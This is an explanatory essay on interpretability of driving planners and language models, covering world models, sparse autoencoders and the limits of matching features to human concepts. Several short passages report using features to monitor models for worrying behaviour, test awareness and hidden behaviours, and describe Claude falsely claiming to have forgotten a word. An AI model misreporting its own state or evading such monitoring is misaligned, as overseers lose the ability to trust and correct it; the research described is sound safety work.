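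| What the network learned to output | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Path only | 70.4 |
| Path and boxes around road users | 82.3 |
| Path and a labelled map of the scene | 85.7 |
| Path, boxes and map | 86.9 |
| Path, boxes, map and classes of road user | 87.8 |

The side tasks raised the score by 17.4 points, which counts against the view that human categories only hinder a model. Supporters of free representations can reply that the labels helped shape z without limiting what else it could contain. Elluswamy calls every output except the car's controls "auxiliary", but also says that these outputs can help the network predict the right controls.

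However, the gain does not show that Wozniak and colleagues' planner used the boxes. Learning to draw boxes may have improved the features for edges, distances and road surfaces, and the planned path may depend on those features instead.

### Predicting activations instead of objects

Most of these side outputs describe the current scene. Engineers can also train a world model, which predicts how the scene will develop. Wayve and Tesla both have world models that generate video, so people can watch the predictions. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes world models as a form of reasoning and credits them with behaviour such as edging forward at a blind turn until the car can see.

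A latent world model predicts future activations instead of future images, so it can omit details that are of little use to a planner, such as the position of every leaf. An encoder turns the current image into an activation, and a predictor estimates the activation that the encoder would produce for an image a few seconds later. During training, the later image comes from the recording, so nobody has to label the data.

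If the encoder produced the same activation for every image, every prediction would be perfect but useless. One remedy is to take the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that is not trained directly on the prediction error.

*ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) builds a planner around a model of this kind. Its encoder divides one front-camera image into 512 patches and represents each with 768 numbers. The predictor estimates these numbers for 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds later, about 1.6 million values. The targets come from a copy of the encoder whose weights move 0.1 per cent of the way towards the current encoder's weights at each update. Training reduces the average absolute difference between the predicted and target values. The predictor also forecasts the car's own velocity, acceleration and navigation command, which people can read.

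The planner starts from the features of the current image and adds information from the predicted features, with a learned weight for each of the four times. It also receives the forecasts of the car's velocity and acceleration. It then refines 20 standard paths and chooses the highest-scoring one. Training on the path error adjusts the encoder but not the predictor, so the predictor learns only to forecast.

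The predicted image features are an explicit prediction with no human vocabulary: no entry has a label such as "pedestrian" or "lane".

On NAVSIM v1, the planner scored 88.9 without the world model. Adding the forecasting task to its training, without giving the planner the forecasts, raised the score to 89.0, a gain no bigger than the usual variation between training runs. When the planner also received the forecasts, it scored 89.6. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the forecasts rather than from learning to make them. A separate change, which directed the planner's attention to the parts of the image along each candidate path, raised the full system's score to 89.9.

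Wang and colleagues also altered the forecasts in a version of the planner that received only the image features. Its score fell from 89.4 to 88.0 when they set the forecasts to zero, and to 87.0 when they substituted forecasts from another scene, so wrong forecasts lowered the score more than removing them did. Shuffling the order of the four forecast times made no difference. The planner evidently uses the forecasts, but apparently not as a second-by-second account of what will happen.

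Forecasts that matched the future more closely did not produce better driving either. When the researchers trained the world model first and then froze it, its forecasts had a similarity of 0.843 to their targets, where 1 is a perfect match, and the planner scored 87.9. The full system had a similarity of only 0.759 but scored 89.9. The two similarities are not strictly comparable, because planning also changes the encoder that supplies the targets in the full system. Still, the result supports letting the driving task shape the representation.

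The score of 88.9 without the world model also supports a free representation. That planner learned without object or map labels and still outscored the best version of PRIX. It started from DINOv3, a vision encoder pretrained without human labels, which may have provided much of the benefit that PRIX got from side tasks. The two planners differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

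Engineers can still decode ForeDrive's forecasts into pictures when they want them. Wang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a decoder to rebuild camera images from the features of real frames. When they applied the decoder to predicted features, it produced coarse pictures in which the road layout, buildings and nearby vehicles were recognisable. The planner never uses these pictures and works with the features themselves, which have no named meanings.

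### Reasons in words

Language is the most flexible readable output. Wayve began working on language in 2021, and its Lingo model could drive, comment on the drive and answer questions about what was risky or what would happen next. Kendall suggests that engineers or regulators could use such conversations to find out why the system did something. Wayve ran its demonstrations on computers outside the car because the model was difficult to run on the hardware in current cars. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) promotes the company's Alpamayo 1.5 model as a way to make safety audits possible. The model generates driving paths and explanations for them.

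How useful an explanation is depends on when the model produces it. Suppose a driving model slows the car and gives the explanation "a car may cut in". If the model generates this sentence first and then uses it as part of the input for the path, replacing it with "the road is clear" might make the car go faster. If the model generates the path first, or generates the path and the sentence separately from the same activation, replacing the sentence cannot change the path.

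Even in the first design, the reason r may have no effect, because the planner still receives z and may learn to ignore r, just as a concept model with access to the raw input can bypass its concepts. If the training sentences come from people explaining a recorded drive afterwards, the model learns to write what a person would say about the scene, which may describe the danger well without explaining what made the model brake.

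According to Elluswamy, Tesla's network can generate reasoning in words before it acts, for example when a road is blocked and the car needs a new route. Doing this all the time would take too long, so the network can also produce the controls directly. If someone later asks it to explain one of these direct decisions, the answer is a side output.

### What the plan relied on

In the 2026 talk, Elluswamy described Tesla's side outputs as "reasoning traces" and said engineers can trace a wrong action back to whatever failed in the reasoning. If a Tesla parks too close to a white car, they can check the three-dimensional reconstruction to see whether the network got the geometry wrong. That check is sensible, but as with UniAD's forecast paths, the reconstruction could be wrong while the planner used the right distances, or the other way round.

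The invented speed network shows how this can mislead. Suppose the network sets the speed from the total slowdown s, which it computes directly from the pixels, and engineers add a head that displays p, the chance of a cut-in. Training the head creates a new entry for p in the shared layers, but the planner still uses only s. On a dry road with a 30 per cent chance of a cut-in, the display correctly shows 30 per cent and the car slows to 24.9 metres per second. Setting the entry for p to zero would leave the speed at 24.9, because the other car's movements affect the speed through s, not p. An engineer watching the display would naturally but wrongly conclude that the displayed forecast slowed the car.

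Researchers who build readable outputs have recognised this problem for years. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a model that can draw a bird's-eye map of its surroundings, but notes that the map does not show how the model makes decisions. Gagvani and colleagues similarly criticise the side outputs and written reasoning of more recent planners for not identifying the internal features that the planners use to generate or choose a path.

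Kendall thinks it is naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be so interpretable that somebody can point to the single line of code or single cause behind an outcome. That is fair, but an engineer investigating a crash would only need to know whether a particular thing on the display affected the outcome.

Hawke and colleagues listed this among the open challenges for learned driving. A car may run a red light because bad weather hid it, or because the network failed to connect it with the car's lane. A traffic-light head could help an engineer determine whether information about the light had reached the shared layers. The engineer would need ablation or steering to find out whether the planner used that information.

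## The case that human concepts are already inside as sparse features

Engineers can learn only about traffic lights from a traffic-light head, and for each new question somebody has to label data and train another head or probe. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, wanted to list what a model represents without choosing the concepts beforehand. They suspected that trained networks already represent many concepts people would recognise, and that these are hard to see only because they overlap in the activations. If so, researchers can separate the concepts after training with a sparse autoencoder and don't need to build readable stages into the network. They developed this method on language models, and most of the evidence comes from those models.

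### Why neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, which is one entry of a layer's activation, can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also mentions an older image model in which one neuron responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A researcher who sees such a neuron become active learns very little about which concept is present.

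Superposition offers an explanation of how a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. If each feature had its own neuron, a layer with 512 neurons could represent only 512 features. But a feature can also be a direction across many neurons, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. The activation is then a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. The drawback is interference, where a feature that is present makes every feature with an overlapping direction look slightly present too.

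Interference does little harm if features are rare. Few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and hardly any of those also contain a DNA sequence, so a network can let the directions for these two features overlap with almost no harm. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks and invented features. Each network had to compress a list of feature values into a shorter list and rebuild the original. When a network had two numbers for five features that were always present, it kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it also stored others, in overlapping directions. With five equally important features, each present 5 per cent of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon.

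Turning negative values into zero was essential because it filtered out part of the interference. Networks without this step gained nothing by storing more features than they had dimensions. These experiments show that superposition occurs in some networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much the results apply to real ones.

If real networks do work this way, researchers can try to recover the features from the activations. They look for a dictionary, a large set of directions from which they can rebuild every activation by adding up only a few. Without the limit to a few, there would be endless ways to write 512 numbers as a sum of thousands of directions, and the search would be impossible.

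Bricken and colleagues had also tried to train networks without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons still responded to unrelated things. To explain this, they imagine four equally common situations, each followed by a different word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. Language-model training measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the network always guesses between two words, and the average error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two situations.

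### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. To train one, researchers run a large amount of text through a finished language model and save the activations of one layer, leaving the model itself unchanged. For each saved activation x, the encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a strength:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

Each row of Wₑ holds the weights for one feature, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU is the rule that replaces negative values with zero. The list f is usually much longer than x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths:

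x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises active features. A larger λ makes the features sparser but may lose information (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). The training uses no human labels.

The autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping each direction at length one. In later work, the Anthropic team instead multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

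Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, popularised a different activation rule. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(Wₑ(x − b)), loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

This lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach that number. At the same level of sparsity, it reconstructed activations more accurately than the penalty did.

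With either rule, some features in large dictionaries stop responding to anything during training. Researchers call these features dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activations that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly. Gao and colleagues started the encoder with the same weights as the decoder, and added a loss term that trained dead features to rebuild whatever the live ones had missed. Their largest dictionary had 16 million features, and only 7 per cent of them died, compared with up to 90 per cent when they trained without such measures.

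### Three features in two numbers

A small example shows both why this can work and where it goes wrong. Suppose that a layer with only two entries has to represent rain, a car about to cut in, and roadworks. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The directions are then 120 degrees apart:

- rain: (1, 0)
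- cut-in: (−0.5, 0.866)
- roadworks: (−0.5, −0.866)

Neither entry stands for any one of them. Rain raises the first entry, while a cut-in or roadworks lowers it.

Suppose the autoencoder has no constants and its encoder weights equal the three directions. To score a feature, the encoder multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. ReLU then sets negative scores to zero.

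| What is present | Activation | Scores for rain, cut-in, roadworks | After ReLU | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Rain and cut-in, each at 1 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.433) |
| All three, each at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

Superposition works only if the features seldom occur together. When only rain is present, the autoencoder rebuilds the activation exactly. When rain and a cut-in occur together, each halves the other's score, so the autoencoder finds the right two features but rebuilds the activation at half its original size. Doubling the encoder weights would fix this case, but rain alone would then score twice what it should. When all three features occur together, their directions cancel, and no decoder could distinguish the result from an empty road on a dry day.

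The example also shows why Gao and colleagues wanted to get rid of the penalty. If rain is present alone at strength 2, reading it as f gives a loss of (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at 1.9, so a trained autoencoder would underestimate the rain even though it has found the right feature. Researchers call this shrinkage. TopK avoids it but limits how many features can be active at once, so with k = 1 it would have to drop either the rain or the cut-in when both were present.

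### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

An autoencoder's features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, pick out the passages where the feature was strongest, and look for what they have in common. At first people did most of this, but language models now usually write the descriptions. To test a description, researchers can give it to a language model, ask it to predict how strong the feature will be on passages it hasn't seen, and compare the predictions with the actual strengths.

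Bricken and colleagues warn, though, that the strongest examples can mislead, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing until somebody looks at their weaker activations. They therefore divided each feature's activation range into 11 bands and judged examples from all of them. A feature's name can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a feature responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it responded to every "stop" still scored well, because the test gave more weight to catching the right cases than to avoiding false alarms.

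### A one-layer model in 2023

Bricken and colleagues started with a very small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion activations from it and used them to train autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of their analysis concerns the autoencoder with 4,096 features. Of those, they excluded 168 that were dead and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples.

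Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 412 bands of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't guess what it represented. The median band for features scored 12, and anything above 8 was quite interpretable. The gap is large, though it depends on the judgement of one person on the team. Features also scored higher than neurons when Claude, a language model, used descriptions of them to predict which tokens they made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

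An autoencoder could pick up patterns in the text that have no effect on the model's output, so good ratings don't show that the model uses the features. The researchers therefore tested individual features, including one for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98 per cent of those where it was strongest. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding it at its highest observed value made the model generate text that fitted the feature's name. The autoencoder had learned only from activations, not from their effects on the output, so its training did not force the feature's effects to match its name.

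Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed the Arabic feature. The neuron that matched it most closely responded to a mixture of languages. Only one neuron in the model had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those 20 was Arabic.

The researchers chose this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to recognise automatically. To test how much the whole dictionary captured, they replaced the layer's activations with versions rebuilt from its features. The model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides, and 94.5 per cent with a dictionary of 131,072 features.

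In a one-layer model, however, features act almost directly on the probabilities for the next token. The Arabic feature, for example, helps produce an explicit prediction of more Arabic. The researchers needed a deeper network to look for anything like an expectation that does not appear in the model's output.

### A commercial model in 2024

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on activations from halfway through the network.

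| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Only about 12 million features in the largest dictionary were alive.

The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. It also responded to the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature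 affects the output in a way that fits its name. But no ordinary text would push the feature anywhere near that level, so the test is weaker evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active when somebody misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt" in any of three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling appeared in English directions. It also responded to division by zero. When the researchers raised the feature's activation during correct code, Claude predicted an error message that the code would never produce. When they set the activation far below zero during faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. An engineer would want something close to this in a driving model, a readable part that changes what the model predicts will happen next.

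The team also ran a gentler test, removing features at their natural strengths. They gave Claude the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared "sad" with "happy" as the next word. Two features mattered most, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness feature was active on "John feels", before the text contained any word for sadness. Claude had apparently inferred John's mood from the quotation, although it was about to output that inference as its next word.

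The method has an advantage over probes when researchers guess the wrong concept. Templeton and colleagues mention a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers first looked for black and white pieces, but the network represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Templeton's team also built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find some of Claude's features. They couldn't interpret any of the probe directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. They acknowledge that this was a weak form of probing, and larger sets of examples might have worked better.

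### Concepts with no feature of their own

Even the largest dictionary left out much of what Claude could talk about. Claude could name all the London boroughs, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were much more likely to have a feature. Common chemical elements nearly always had one, while rare elements often did not. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Finding every feature in every layer with these methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

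An activation can contain information about a concept even if the dictionary has no single feature for it. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. A researcher who searched the dictionary for a New York City feature would not find one, and could wrongly conclude that the model had no representation of the city.

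To judge completeness another way, Gao and colleagues trained their dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and ran the model with one layer's activations replaced by the dictionary's reconstructions. Its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. Yet the same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on a measure like the one that gave Bricken and colleagues 79 per cent. That measure compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from deleting the activations, which is so great that even a poor reconstruction looks good. The two teams' results come from different models and different kinds of layer, but they suggest treating high percentages of this sort with caution.

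### What researchers use the features for now

Anthropic staff have since started using sparse features to investigate model behavior. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), they typically start with a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important features that were active in it, such as features for distress or for awareness of being in a test. They can then use these features as probes to monitor other conversations, or build attribution graphs, which estimate how features affect later features and the output.

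The features also appear in Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models. Anthropic used them, alongside other methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The contents list of its April card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on monitoring internal activations during reinforcement learning and another on the representations behind destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of that card, gives feature names such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

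Other groups have used the features in different ways. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent looks for hidden behaviours in language models, and one of its tools gives it a list of named features, from which another model has removed those that concern only syntax or other low-level details. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses features during further training to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses a shared set of features to compare models. Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to speech recognition, to robots that act on images and language, and to driving planners.

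Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compares the features active in English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features than the first ones. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer, so the increase was probably not just a build-up of stray activations. The increase fits the idea that the model builds a fuller, partly language-independent representation of the meaning as it processes more text.

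### Averaging over a whole turn

Anthropic's June 2026 note describes two practical problems that this use has exposed. An autoencoder works on one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations. Many of the features are also "boring" because they concern syntax or the particular words used.

Researchers have changed the method to deal with such problems. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2026) makes some features behave similarly on neighbouring tokens, so that they follow the meaning of a passage rather than single words. *RESAE* (Poduval, Yeung et al., 2026) addresses the waste of having separate dictionaries for several layers encode the same information as it passes through the network.

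Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, took a simpler approach. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and trained an autoencoder on the averages:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Details that change from word to word largely cancel out, while properties of the whole message, such as its topic or tone, remain. The researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model whose activations have 3,584 entries, and about 1.58 million turns from real conversations. Their dictionary had 32,768 features and described each turn with about 128 of them, regardless of the turn's length.

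In one example from Der and colleagues, the assistant answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9. The correct answer is 88. An ordinary autoencoder found features for digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged one found a feature named "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The researchers take this as a sign that averaging brings out the error. But Claude named the feature after reading its 25 strongest examples. If models usually get such puzzles wrong, a feature that responded only to the type of puzzle could have received the same name. Testing the feature on a correct answer to the same puzzle would help distinguish the two possibilities.

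The researchers picked their examples by hand, but they also ran a broader comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. It chose the turn-averaged features as the better description of the whole turn 77 per cent of the time. When it used the features to pick the right turn from ten, it was correct 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones, which often identify specific words.

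Averaging also discards information, as the reconstruction errors show. An error of 1 is what an autoencoder would get by outputting nothing but zeros.

| Autoencoder | Error on a turn's average | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary, one token at a time | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested version uses half its dictionary to rebuild the average and the whole dictionary to rebuild single tokens. It does almost as well as the specialised autoencoder on both tasks.

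Turn-averaged features are probably good for searching long conversations for worrying behaviour, but they are less suited to finding a brief internal prediction. If a model selected a rhyme word at the end of one line, and this affected only a few tokens' activations, averaging over the whole poem could easily hide it.

### What holders of this view claim

The strongest form of this view would be that activations are nothing but features, so a complete dictionary would contain everything a network represents. Bricken and colleagues, who helped develop the method, took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They did think features exist in some sense beyond a single model, because they found a very similar Arabic feature in a second network trained from a different random starting point.

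Templeton and colleagues called superposition a useful theory that researchers had not tested much. They thought it quite plausible that some features are shapes with several dimensions, which a list of single directions would describe badly. They also had no way to tell how good a dictionary was, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, which are not the same as describing the model faithfully. Other researchers have since asked whether the same features appear when the dictionary size or training run changes, and whether random networks produce equally convincing features.

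Proponents of this view claim that sparse features are much easier to interpret than neurons, and that changing a feature often changes the output in the way its name suggests. In one of their examples, a prompt asked Claude to forget a word. Claude replied that it had, although a model of this kind can't forget a word that is still in the text. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflict was active. When the researchers raised it to twice its usual maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. The researchers hadn't expected to find that feature there, and would have had no reason to train a probe for it.

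Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying, and they do not claim that the presence of a feature shows what a model will do. Claude has features related to lying and to AI taking control, but a model needs some representation of lying to understand a crime novel. Likewise, a pedestrian feature in a driving model would not show that the model predicted a pedestrian would cross.

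## The case that internal representations need not match human concepts

A driving model will have a pedestrian feature only if something in its training favours dividing up the road the way people do. Sceptics point out that the training error does not favour this division over others. They accept that researchers have found features for Arabic and the Golden Gate Bridge, but doubt that such features are typical of what a network uses, or that people would recognise the rest if they found them.

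### The same output from different numbers

As the speed example showed, training can't distinguish between two versions of a network that always give the same output. The two versions can even hold exactly the same information in different numbers. Suppose a layer holds the activation h = (3, 1), and the next step multiplies the entries by the weights (2, −1) and adds the results:

2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5

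Now let the layer hold the sum and the difference of those two numbers, (4, 2), and change the weights to (0.5, 1.5):

0.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 5

Both versions give the same output for every activation, because ½(h₁ + h₂) + 1.5(h₁ − h₂) = 2h₁ − h₂. More generally, for any invertible matrix A, a network with activation Ah and weights wA⁻¹ gives the same output as the original, because (wA⁻¹)(Ah) = wh. If h₁ stood for the chance of a cut-in and h₂ for rain, the entries of the recoded layer would be their sum and difference, so neither entry would represent the cut-in or the rain alone.

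A linear probe could easily recover the chance of a cut-in after this change, because half the sum of the new entries, (4 + 2) / 2, gives back the 3. The chance is still represented by a direction, though no longer by a single entry. The argument is therefore much stronger against reading meanings off individual entries than against looking for directions. But a deep network could also store a curved function of the number, such as its cube, and undo it in a later layer. A linear probe would then recover the number less accurately from the stored value.

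Real networks have less freedom because many layers apply a rule to each entry separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. This rule turns h = (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first replace the entries with their sum and difference, (2, 4), the rule changes nothing, and after converting back, the next layer would receive (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). With this rule, engineers can still reorder the entries or multiply them by positive numbers and compensate in the next layer, but they can't mix the entries freely.

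A sparsity penalty, which penalises active entries, would also favour some coordinates over others. When only the first property is present, the original activation (3, 0) has one active entry and the recoded one, (3, 3), has two, so the penalty would favour the original. Some optimisers, the programs that adjust the weights, scale the step for each weight separately, so the choice of coordinates can also affect the result of training.

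Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in a linear autoencoder, which has no rule like the one above, in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They proved that the training procedure selects one of the invertible recodings that the last layer can undo, and that this selection determines whether the distances between activations agree across training runs. Tests on such autoencoders confirmed the main predictions, but results from networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of them.

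The training error does not determine which coordinates a model uses internally. Training as a whole probably narrows the choice, but towards coordinates that are sparse or suit the optimiser. It favours human concepts only if they happen to have one of these properties.

### Features without a human meaning

The strong feature hypothesis is that a network computes entirely with definite directions and that a person could understand each of them in isolation. It combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

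There is good evidence for the weak linear hypothesis, that networks represent many of the quantities they use as directions, because probes and sparse autoencoders keep finding such directions. These findings don't establish the strong linear hypothesis, that networks represent everything this way, because researchers would find the same directions even if the network represented some quantities differently. Monosemanticity is a further assumption. Even if a network computed only with directions, in superposition, many of them could be meaningless to a person who looked at them one at a time.

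A counter in an ordinary computer program shows how this could happen. A program that repeats a step ten times counts the repetitions. The count is a definite variable, but it need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who collected the inputs for which it reached 7 might find nothing in common among them. If a network held a variable like this, researchers who name features from the inputs that activate them most strongly would probably misname it or call it uninterpretable, although it would make sense to anyone who knew the procedure.

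Human concepts don't come in fixed units. "Dog", for example, could count as one concept or as many, one for each breed. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary may instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". All nine would be easy to name, even though the network uses only six directions.

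A network may also have no feature for something it can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a rule written down somewhere in a system, from tacit ones, where the system just behaves in accordance with the rule. A chess program can move its knights legally without any part that stands for how knights move. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, searches through many possible continuations before choosing a move, and the reason for its choice may lie in the whole search rather than in any one activation. The invented speed network that computes the slowdown s straight from the pixels is also tacit in this sense.

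People who work with sparse features can accept most of this. The weak hypothesis is enough if they want to find a worrying feature and show that it affects the output. The criticism matters more if they want to guarantee safety. Engineers who listed every feature of a driving model, judged them all harmless and concluded that the model was safe would be relying on the strong hypothesis, because a tacit expectation would not be on the list. However, AlphaZero is a convenient example for sceptics because its search is a separate program built around the network. Language models have no such program, though many small rules of thumb in their layers could still add up to an expectation.

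### Three grades of correspondence

It is hard to judge whether a feature matches a human concept without defining a match. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples. The concept "cut-in" is the set C of all scenes in which a car cuts in or, strictly, the set of activations those scenes produce. A feature also has a set, N, of everything that activates it. Zhang and colleagues define three ways for the two sets to agree, which an invented collection of 100 scenes with 10 cut-ins can illustrate.

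| Grade | Requirement | A feature for cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | N contains all of C | Active in all 10 cut-ins, and perhaps in 30 other scenes |
| Separation | Within the data, N is exactly C | Active in the 10 cut-ins and in none of the other 90 scenes |
| Approximation | N fits C across the whole activation space, with an error of at most ε | Also inactive in nearly all of the empty space where no scene falls |

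The error in the last row is the probability that an input drawn from a chosen distribution over the space falls in one set but not the other. Several features together can also represent a concept, and N is then the set of inputs that activate all of them.

Detection is a very weak requirement, because a feature that is always active detects every concept. Separation is much harder, because the feature must also be inactive when the concept is absent. Even the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found does not meet this standard, since about a fifth of the tokens that activated it were not Arabic.

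Geometry also limits which concepts features can separate. A feature that uses the ReLU rule is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept only if a flat boundary divides the concept's examples from all the others. The region where several such features are active together can have no dents or holes, so even many features combined this way cannot separate a concept whose examples surround those of another.

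Zhang and colleagues searched 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, for features that matched an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the feature that was active on the fewest tokens while still covering 70 per cent of those starting with the letter. The tokens that activated the feature roughly matched those starting with the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and "the letter near the start" would have described it better. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a routine test could easily have missed the mismatch.

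Yet many of the features were close to things people have words for. When the broader feature above a feature was fairly specific, the two formed a sensible hierarchy 70 per cent of the time, with Reuters and CNN under news media, for example. A feature for forms of "add" and another for sorting verbs overlapped on "add", "insert" and "delete", a group that is easy to understand although nobody had listed it. Other overlaps were meaningless. First letters are also an odd test for a model that reads whole tokens. Some of the mismatch may come from the autoencoders rather than Gemma.

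### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide evidence of features much further from human concepts. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often exploit patterns that help to classify ordinary images, whereas many researchers had treated the mistakes as flaws in the networks.

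They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful, whether or not it is robust.

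To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They might alter a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this to every training picture, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures. In one version they chose each picture's new label at random. In another, they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "cat".

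| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

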